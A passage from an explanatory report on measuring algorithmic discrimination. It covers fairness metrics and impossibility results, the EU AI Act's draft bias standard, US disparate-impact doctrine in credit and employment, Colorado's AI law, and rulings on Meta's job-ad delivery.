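| No equally accurate model has a smaller gap | Every accurate model may have a large gap |

The list can be long even when the lawyers have read the rule properly. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) argue in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem* that a law often permits several technical versions of the same obligation, some more legally adequate than others. They contrast this with ethics, where a developer can argue for its own standard of fairness and then meet it. A court or regulator makes the final decision on whether a system meets a legal obligation, usually after the system is in use. Until then, the developer's lawyers can only estimate what it would accept. A good value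 on a metric can therefore make it plausible that a system is lawful, but cannot prove it.

Hanson and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary bank that trains a model to flag possible money laundering. EU law forbids the bank to flag people because of their sex. The bank's team could delete the gender column before training, with or without also adjusting decisions to bring the results for men and women closer together. To protect personal data, it could limit the number of training records, with or without also applying k-anonymity (k = 7). It also considers two types of model. The team trains and compares all eight combinations before choosing.

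The paper's figures are hypothetical, but they show how much discretion a bank has in choosing a model. The bank chooses one that catches 93% of laundering transactions (a recall of 0.93) and has a gender disparity of 0.11 between men and women with similar assets and sources of wealth. Another of the eight models has a recall of 0.89 and a disparity of 0.03. Out of 1,000 laundering transactions, the chosen model would miss 70 and the other 110. The bank justifies its choice by saying that some disparity is expected and that unmeasured circumstances probably explain part of it.

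A judge might accept this. But the bank's records would show that it could have made the disparity much smaller with a modest sacrifice, and an opponent would most like to know that. Its legal team also expects k-anonymity to suffice for data protection, but Cohen and Nissim's attack gives reason to doubt that. The method makes such choices visible but doesn't ensure that they are correct. Hanson and colleagues have the lawyers commit to an interpretation of each obligation before anyone trains a model, to reduce the temptation to pick a convenient one.

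### Testing a property before relying on it

A property is worth measuring only if it tracks the harm the duty concerns, and does so equally well in every group. An algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care failed the second condition. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to observe directly, so the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

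*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs. The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only its inputs and accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

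Of the patients the algorithm automatically put forward for extra care, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity in illness between the groups would have raised that share to 46.5%. No fairness formula could have made up for the original mistake, because comparing the algorithm's errors in each group would have meant comparing errors in predicting bills.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with a second measure of need, the number of chronic conditions in each patient's records, separately for each group. Similarly, a lender that defines creditworthy applicants as those who miss no payments should check whether missed payments mean the same thing in each group. If it charges one group higher interest, some of that group's missed payments will reflect the price of the loan rather than the borrower's reliability.

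Even a property that passes will leave things out, and the team should record them next to the metric. A group-wide figure can hide discrimination against an individual, who has a legal right of their own. Hanson and colleagues also point out that courts keep reinterpreting the law, so a metric that made sense during development may mean less a few years later. The New Jersey lender might note that its metric compares approval rates among applicants, ignores prices and advertising, and needs review when a court rules on the state's regulation.

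### The EU AI Act and its draft bias standard

In the EU, companies will do much of this work under a technical standard. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring among them. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce such biases, but the article names no metric. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) explains that the Act fixes what companies must achieve and the standards define how. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the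 law.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The main reason was that the standards were late, so companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A type of system lawfully on the market before the duties apply to it can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

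The first standard supporting the Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal on October 14, 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, and opened for public comment the same month. According to Napolitano, it would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, race, disability and age. For each risk, the provider would have to choose a metric and justify the choice. It would also have to set its error tolerances before testing. The provider would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

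This would meet two of the conditions for an auditable metric, since the provider sets its criterion in advance and the system can fail. The draft also sensibly requires a test to show that a system is acceptable, instead of starting from the presumption that it is. A provider with records of only 30 applicants from a minority could not pass just by reporting that it found no significant gap.

The draft is weaker on real-world outcomes, because it only recommends testing them, while it requires tests of the data and the system's output. The provider of a CV-sorting tool must therefore test whom the tool recommends but not whom employers hire. The health-care algorithm might have passed such a test if its developer had persuaded the authorities that accuracy in predicting costs was a suitable metric.

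The scope can also be read narrowly. According to the abstract in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, the standard covers "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". What counts as unwanted depends on how those companies specified the system. The abstract's wording is that the scope "includes" such bias, which leaves room for other kinds, but a company could still argue that a disparity it never specified as unwanted falls outside the standard.

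Some objections concern who writes the standard. Which kind of unfairness matters most is partly a political question, and a technical committee has no obvious mandate to answer it. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, lists legitimacy among the limits of standardisation. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised this with the Commission on November 27.

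Napolitano's objections concern how the standard will work in practice. Developers will assess most systems for employment, credit, education and welfare themselves, because these systems will not need an external audit before deployment. A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk, though Cooley notes that the provider must still register it in an EU database. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. People rejected by an automated system have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how much error it considered acceptable.

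Discrimination that nobody outside the company can see may go unchallenged for a long time. Napolitano's example is how Facebook delivered job advertisements, which the campaign group Global Witness investigated. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. Meta was defending a different property, relevance to the user, and a company that writes its own bias profile might well choose to measure relevance too.

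Still, there is a good case for letting providers choose the metric. Several fairness metrics conflict when groups differ, as the draft acknowledges, and Napolitano accepts that there is no single right answer. A wrongly rejected job applicant, a wrongly refused borrower and a wrongly failed student suffer different harms, so a regulator that imposed one formula on all three systems would probably choose badly for at least one of them. The provider also usually knows more about its system's mistakes than the regulator does.

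This argument supports letting providers propose a metric. It gives less support for letting them set their own tolerance, because how much error applicants should have to tolerate is not a technical question. It also gives no reason to keep either choice secret, since providers could publish both without revealing their code or training data.

### Disparate impact in US credit law

US courts developed a test for disparate impact in employment cases, starting with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The challenger must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer or lender, who must show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. If the employer or lender does so, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need about as well.

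Each stage requires different evidence. In the earlier lending example, the first stage would start with the approval rates of 56% and 44%. For the second, the bank would show that its model predicts repayment. For the third, someone has to build other models. Suppose a second model halves the gap, approving 55% of group A and 49% of group B, with no increase in defaults. The bank would then find the first model hard to defend. If defaults rose slightly, the two sides would have to argue about what "as well" means, because the test doesn't set a numerical threshold.

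Romero reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association, in its suit against New Jersey, objects that the state's rule makes a housing or home-lending business prove that a less discriminatory alternative didn't exist, which the Association says reverses federal law. This is a heavy burden for machine learning because engineers can train a practically unlimited number of models, so even a lender that searched thoroughly can't show that there isn't a better one.

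Regulation B applied this "effects test" to credit from 1977 until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule took effect in July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in one of the suits against the rule, sets out the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if they act as proxies for a protected attribute and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A statistician can measure how closely ZIP codes track race, but establishing the lender's intent would require design documents, emails and testimony about why it used ZIP codes.

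The bureau's reason is its conclusion, quoted by KPMG, that the "statutory language does not authorize disparate-impact liability". It considers following that language more important than the interests of people who had relied on the old rule. NCLC replies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and that the Supreme Court read similar language in *Griggs* to cover effects. NCLC adds that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the prohibition, and later amended the Act several times without removing the effects test.

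In 2015 the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, at issue in that case, also forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The credit statute has no such phrase, which is the bureau's best argument, but the statute's history favours the bureau's critics. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, though that does not settle what the statute means.

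Opponents also object to the incentives that disparate-impact rules create. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability in New Jersey is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. This argument has some force when a lender adjusts its model to narrow a racial gap, but much less when it only measures the gap, because a bank can calculate approval rates by race without using race to decide on any application. Rouzer gives the plaintiffs' answer, which is that the old rule applied only to policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

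A lender would be unwise to stop measuring effects because of the new rule. The courts, not the bureau, will ultimately decide what the credit statute means. The Fair Housing Act and some state laws also still cover effects.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before the duty took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing it. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, the new law also removed requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general.

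Critics of the old Act considered it too broad, too burdensome and too vague. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes the repeal as removing "vague standards". Elon Musk's company xAI had sued, claiming that parts of the Act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC, however, objects that the repeal removed important safety and testing requirements.

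The complaint of vagueness was partly fair. "Reasonable care" does not specify which gap to measure or how large a gap is acceptable, so two companies with very different results could both claim to have taken it. But courts apply the same phrase in negligence cases, and they could have used the required impact assessments to judge a company's care. The legislature could also have asked the attorney general to specify metrics. The replacement also has vague terms. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, and offers human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

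The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must tell people when they use a covered system and, if the result is adverse, explain the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. People can ask companies to correct inaccurate data. An auditor can easily check compliance by comparing the dates of decisions and notices and reading a sample of the explanations. A company could pass that audit while its system rejected one group far more often than another, and anyone challenging the gap would have to rely on Colorado's general discrimination laws.

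## Choosing a fairness metric

Anyone challenging a gap between groups must first specify which measure they are comparing. In the lending example, the two groups have different approval rates but the same error rates. Each common complaint about unequal treatment corresponds to a different formula, and when the groups differ, a system that satisfies one formula will usually fail another.

### Metrics for comparing groups

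Four of the common metrics need only the counts of true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN). A system satisfies a metric if the quantity in the second column is the same in every group.

| Metric | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 56% | 44% | Fewer of us get loans |
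| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | You refuse more of us who would have repaid |
| Equalised odds | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | You make more mistakes about us |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 72.7% | You approve only the safest of us |

Demographic parity compares selection rates. An auditor can express the gap as a difference (0.12) or as an impact ratio (44/56, or 0.786). Its drawback is that a bank could close the gap by approving people in group B at random. Napolitano gives a hiring example in which 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 are qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group must include at least 10 unqualified people from the second. Under equal opportunity, a tool that finds 80% of the qualified candidates in each group would recommend 40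 people from the first and 16 from the second.

Equal opportunity covers only people who merit the favourable decision. Equalised odds adds the false positive rate, which matters to borrowers as well as the bank because someone who defaults can end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

Predictive parity compares how often approved applicants in each group repay. Of the 1,000 people the bank approves across both groups, 800 would repay. If the bank bases a single interest rate on that 80%, it will overcharge group A, whose approved members repay 85.7% of the time, and undercharge group B.

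Many models produce a score before anyone makes a decision. Calibration requires the score to mean the same thing in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Here Y is 1 if the person repays, S is the score and A is the group. If 100 people in group B have a score of 70%, about 70 of them should repay. Calibration addresses the complaint that a score overstates the risk of lending to one group, but it is a weak guarantee on its own. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay, a bank could give everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, even though the bank had judged every applicant by group alone.

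### Comparing people in similar positions

An applicant may complain of doing worse than people in the same financial position, which an overall approval rate can't show. Conditional demographic disparity addresses this. Calegari, in *AI Fairness Compliance*, starts from the unconditional version, which is a group's share of all refusals minus its share of all approvals. Group B has 56% of the refusals and 44% of the approvals, so its demographic disparity is 0.12. For the conditional version, the analyst divides applicants by some relevant factor, makes the same subtraction within each part, and averages the results, weighted by the number of people:

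CDD = Σ (n_r / n) × (share of refusals in r − share of approvals in r)

A value above zero means the group does worse than others in comparable positions. Suppose the bank's applicants differ in how much they already owe.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low debt | 512 of 800 (64%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| High debt | 48 of 200 (24%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| All | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

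Within each level of debt, group B's share of refusals equals its share of approvals, so the conditional disparity is zero. The whole gap comes from group B having more people with high debt.

Whether that clears the bank depends on why group B has more debt. If earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, conditioning on debt removes the effect of that discrimination from the figure. Calegari suggests school funding and parents' education as possible factors to condition on in a system that predicts which students are at risk of failing. But comparing students at equally funded schools can't show harm caused by unequal funding.

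Ignoring legitimate factors, such as qualifications, also causes mistakes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that demographic parity can flag a hiring system just because sex correlates with a legitimate qualification. A system can also look fair on average while ranking women below men with identical qualifications. Reporting the gap both with and without conditioning shows readers how much the chosen factor explains. A disparity against group B among people with low debt could still cancel one in its favour among people with high debt, so the average can hide both.

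Individual fairness takes the comparison down to pairs of people. Cynthia Dwork, who helped define differential privacy, and colleagues proposed it in 2012:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how differently the system M treats them. The formula addresses the complaint of an applicant who was refused a loan that somebody just like them got. The difficulty is choosing d, because a bank must decide, for example, how similar a nurse with a car loan is to a plumber with a mortgage. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* objects that individual fairness only moves the subjective choice into the distance function.

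Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses the complaint that the bank would have approved the same person had they belonged to another group:

Pr(Ŷ_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_b = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ_a is the decision about a person in group a, and Ŷ_b is the decision if that same person had been in group b. Changing the entry for race in the application isn't enough to find Ŷ_b, because race may also have affected where the person lives and what they earn. The analyst needs a causal model of those effects, but the bank's records can't fully confirm one. Two competent experts could draw different causal diagrams and disagree about the same refusal, so an auditor can only check the result against a stated model.

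### Why the metrics conflict

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. If p is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

predictive value = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

With t at 0.8 and f at 0.2 in both groups, the first formula gives 56% for group A and 44% for group B, as before. The second gives 0.48/0.56, or 85.7%, for group A and 0.32/0.44, or 72.7%, for group B. The model treats repayers the same in both groups, and defaulters too, so both gaps come from the different base rates.

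Closing one gap can widen another. To reach a 56% selection rate in group B, the bank would have to approve another 120 people. If it chose them at random from those it had refused, about 17 would repay and 103 would default, and the group's predictive value would fall to 60%. Choosing the least risky of the refused applicants would give a better result, but the bank's model still classifies them as poor risks.

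Alexandra Chouldechova proved a general version of the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If v is the predictive value, the definitions imply that

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If two groups have the same v and t but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates, unless the system produces no false positives or approves nobody who merits approval. To match group A's predictive value in group B while still approving 80% of group B's creditworthy members, the bank would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 20% to 8.9%. Group B's selection rate would then fall to 37%, widening the gap in approvals to almost 19 percentage points.

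Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who would repay, and the same average score across groups for people who would not. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

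The proof for two groups is short. Let x be the average score of a group's repayers and y that of its defaulters. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 1 and y = 0, which makes the right-hand side 0/0. In the lending example, the bank could turn its decisions into calibrated scores by giving each person the repayment rate of everyone in their group who received the same decision. Creditworthy people would then have an average score of 74% in group A and 61% in group B.

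The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* recounts the reply from Flores and colleagues, who found that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both findings can be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again within two years. These figures don't show why the rates differ, or whether arrests measured reoffending equally well in both groups.

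The theorems are easy to overstate, because how much the metrics conflict depends on the actual rates and the chosen tolerance. If the base rates were 60% and 57%, the same error rates would give selection rates of 56% and 54.2%, and predictive values of 85.7% and 84.1%. A bank with a tolerance of two percentage points would then pass every metric in the first table. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

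Some pairs of metrics are compatible even when base rates differ a lot. If the bank approved 400 people in each group, and 320 of those approved in each group would repay, it would satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. It would fail equal opportunity, because it would approve 53% of the creditworthy people in group A and 80% of those in group B.

The theorems also apply to a fixed decision and fixed data, but a bank can change both. With better information about applicants, it might raise the true positive rate to 95% and cut the false positive rate to 5% in both groups. The predictive values would then be much closer than before, at 96.6% and 92.7%. But the selection rates would move apart, to 59% and 41%, because a more accurate model selects each group at a rate closer to its base rate. To narrow that gap without making more mistakes, the bank would have to help more of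 group B to repay, perhaps with smaller loans or lower interest.

### Matching metrics to legal doctrines

A discrimination law usually determines which comparison comes first, even when it doesn't supply a formula.

| Doctrine | Metrics that fit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | A check of the model's inputs; counterfactual fairness for suspected proxies | Why the organisation chose the inputs |
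| US disparate impact, first stage | Demographic parity, as a difference or a ratio | Whether the practice is justified |
| US disparate impact, later stages | Calibration and predictive parity; selection rates under alternative models | How much accuracy an organisation must give up |
| EU indirect discrimination | Demographic disparity, with and without conditioning | Whom to compare, what to condition on, and how large a gap matters |

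In a US disparate impact case, satisfying equal opportunity would not protect the bank at the first stage, because the challenger can cite the impact ratio of 0.786. The bank could use its equal error rates later, as evidence that the model tracks repayment in both groups. Setting a lower cut-off score for group B to close the gap would be legally risky, because the bank would then be using a protected attribute to decide on applications.

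Ferrara proposes a statistical test for unequal treatment. The test trains a second model to predict each person's protected attribute from how much each input raised or lowered their score. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates match. The test can catch a model that favours women on one input and penalises them on another. It is also stricter than US disparate treatment law, because a lender that uses income could fail whenever average incomes differ between groups.

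EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces the idea of indirect discrimination to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs*, which influenced European law. Direct discrimination is lawful only under specific exceptions, such as one that lets a women's clothing brand recruit only women as models. A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that a neutral practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The EU's Racial Equality Directive describes the harm as a "particular disadvantage" compared with other people, so a difference in selection rates is again the natural starting point.

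Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European equality law can't be formalised much further, because judges decide in each case which group was disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, what evidence to admit and how large a disparity must be. A program with a fixed cut-off couldn't have reproduced the European Court of Justice's reasoning in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example. The case concerned a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could satisfy the rule, but added that a lesser gap might count if it persisted for years.

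Wachter and colleagues wanted courts to have better statistics, so they proposed conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence. A judge would see the figure but could still reject the factor it conditions on or find the gap justified. This seems right for a court that hears one dispute at a time. It is less useful to a company whose model makes thousands of decisions a day, because the company needs a threshold for deciding when to investigate.

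### Attempts at a legally grounded metric

Calegari tries to supply such a number by taking an existing fairness metric, conditioning it on factors that lawyers and affected people consider relevant, and averaging the results. For a model that predicts a continuous quantity, such as an exam result, the method applies many cut-offs and reports the proportion of them at which the disparity stays within a tolerance ε for every group. Calegari tested this with the education quality agency of the Canary Islands, on a system that ranks students by predicted performance to find those who might drop out.

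The paper calls its metrics "legally valid", which is too strong, because Calegari leaves the fairness verdict to legal experts and doesn't settle on a value for ε, so the threshold for passing remains undecided. The agency's participation shows that stakeholders can agree on relevant factors, but not that a court would accept them. The method is more useful for preparing evidence, and a company using it has to name the factors it uses to explain a gap.

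*Legally grounded fairness objectives* has a bolder proposal, which is to let damages in past discrimination cases determine how much each kind of unfairness matters. Its objective is

LGFO = Σ_m P(m) × Σ_x C(ŷ, y_m)

P(m) is the probability that a court would prefer fairness measure m. C is the expected damages for a person x whose actual decision ŷ differs from y_m, the decision they would have received under m. The algorithm then looks for the cut-off score in each group that minimises the total.

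On the COMPAS data, the chosen cut-offs were 0.54 for one group and 0.41 for the other, which slightly favoured African Americans. The gap in demographic parity fell from 0.236 to 0.029, and the violation of equalised odds fell from 0.162 to 0.033. Accuracy dropped from 67.0% to 65.7%. However, the violation of sufficiency, which is related to calibration and concerns whether a prediction means the same thing in each group, rose from 0.062 to 0.154.

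This method at least gives a reason for the weights, which an engineer might otherwise choose by personal preference. But few courts use formal fairness measures, so lawyers would have to estimate P(m), and damages vary between jurisdictions. Awards are also a poor guide to harms that victims rarely discover, because people only sue over harms they know about. And using separate cut-offs for each race could itself be disparate treatment under US law, which the method is meant to follow.

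### The rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

Two European decisions show which comparison equality bodies make in practice. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures, according to an October 2026 interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that Facebook showed receptionist ads to women 97% of the time and mechanic ads to men 96% of the time. Across the countries tested, ads for stereotypically male jobs were shown to men 90.9% of the time and ads for stereotypically female jobs to women 78.6% of the time, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination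 in its advertising model*.

These percentages describe the audience and are not selection rates. To calculate a selection rate, an auditor would also need the number of men and women who could have seen each advertisement. For the mechanic jobs, these numbers hardly matter. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the advertisements, a woman was about one twenty-fourth as likely as a man to see them. Even if women were only a quarter of the potential audience, the impact ratio would be 0.125.

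On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the investigation created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped people and to counteract any stereotyping, but Meta had not shown that it did so.

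In the Dutch case, Meta acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm", according to the ruling, which Dotto quotes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute nevertheless treated the discrimination as indirect, so its finding rested on the system's effect. It did not treat every gap as unlawful. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the research also found differences by age, but that the Institute found no age discrimination.

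The French regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination by sex in its decision of October 10, 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The regulator gave Meta three months to correct the problem, Anadolu Ajansı reports. Meta rejected the French finding. In the Dutch case, it had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Dutch decision isn't legally binding, though Dotto notes that a court would have to consider it.

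Meta argued in France that its algorithms look for the people most interested, which amounts to choosing a different metric. If interest is the right label, an auditor should compare how often interested men and interested women see the advertisement. This metric is called equal opportunity. In an invented example, 10% of men and 5% of women would click on an advertisement for a mechanic's job. An algorithm that maximised clicks using only each user's sex would show the advertisement only to men. If there were equal numbers of men and women, a third of the interested people would be women, and none of them would see it. A real difference in interest could therefore justify some gap in delivery, but not one as large as this algorithm would create.

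The label is also suspect because, according to MediaLaws, the algorithm learns from users' clicks, and nobody can click on a job that Facebook hasn't shown them. Bannor adds that a profile of someone's interests doesn't show whether they are suited or qualified for the job. Facebook's job ads also differ from a brand's ads in a sports magazine, which Meta compares them to. Anyone can pick up the magazine, but a woman looking for work as a mechanic can't tell which vacancies Facebook has kept from her.

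Demographic disparity was therefore the better first metric for these cases. Meta could have responded with a conditional figure, such as the disparity among users with a mechanic's qualification, provided that the qualification data did not come from the algorithm's own predictions. If the gap had largely disappeared, Meta would have had a much stronger defence.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice can start with how much harm each kind of error does, and to whom. When a wrongful refusal does the most harm, as with extra medical care, equal opportunity is a natural candidate. When a positive result harms the person, as with an accusation of fraud, the false positive rate matters more. When people act on the score itself, as a judge might in setting bail or a lender in setting an interest rate, calibration is hard to do without. When the decision gives access to an opportunity and there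 is no sound reason to allocate it unequally, demographic parity fits best.

Next, the team should check whether it can trust the labels. Equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all depend on a record of who repaid, reoffended or was qualified, so bias in that record biases the metric. A bank can calculate predictive parity from the loans it made, but not equal opportunity, which also depends on whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, though some would default. If there is no trustworthy label, the team can still use demographic parity or conditional demographic disparity, but it should check the conditioning factor just as carefully.

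The last step is to identify the comparison used in the law. A mortgage lender in New Jersey has to know its selection rates, even if its staff think equal opportunity is fairer, because the state's rule covers disproportionate effects. In the EU, a lender would also need to explain its choice of comparison group and of any conditioning factor. If the legal comparison differs from the one suggested by the costs and the labels, the lender should measure both. The legal comparison would show its legal exposure, and the other might reveal harm that the legal one misses, for example when a model approves both groups at the same rate but picks the wrong people in one of them.

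## Setting the threshold and the sample size

After choosing a comparison, a lender or employer still needs to know how large a gap is too large and how many people it must observe to detect a gap of that size. In the lending example, the approval rate is 44% for group B and 56% for group A, so the impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.786. For almost fifty years, US agencies that enforce employment law have compared such ratios with 0.8, a cut-off known as the four-fifths rule.

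### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of August 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted them jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. One stated aim was to hold the federal government to the same principles as other employers (EEOC, 2016).

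According to EEOC (2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and don't regard a higher ratio as evidence of it. They may still treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. They may also decide that a larger gap isn't adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and could easily be chance, or if a special recruiting programme made a group's applicants atypical.

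An employer below the rule's threshold must show that its test or interview is a valid way of choosing people for the job, and must look into alternatives with less adverse impact. Keeping no records does not reliably avoid these requirements, because the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if the employer has unusually few members of the group in that job.

The guidelines do not bind courts as a statute would. EEOC (2026) states that under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the commission can make binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

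The Uniform Guidelines may also soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the guidelines stay in force until the EEOC finishes that process, and that no agency can abolish disparate impact liability in employment because Congress wrote it into Title VII. Employers could therefore lose the guidelines' numerical threshold but remain subject to disparate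 impact liability.

Many engineers know the rule only as a function in a software toolkit. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how fairness researchers turned it into a metric called "disparate impact", as if a ratio below 0.8 were the legal finding. In court, such a ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they must also decide which population to compare, whether the practice caused the gap and whether the defendant can justify it.

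The metric also differs from the rule it is based on. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, while the version that Watkins and colleagues criticise compares a minority with the majority. Suppose a bank approves 56% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 46% of another. The last group's ratio is 0.82 when compared with the majority, which passes, but 0.77 when compared with the group with the highest rate, which fails. If the two minorities are the same size and the analyst merges them, their combined ratio to the majority is 0.95.

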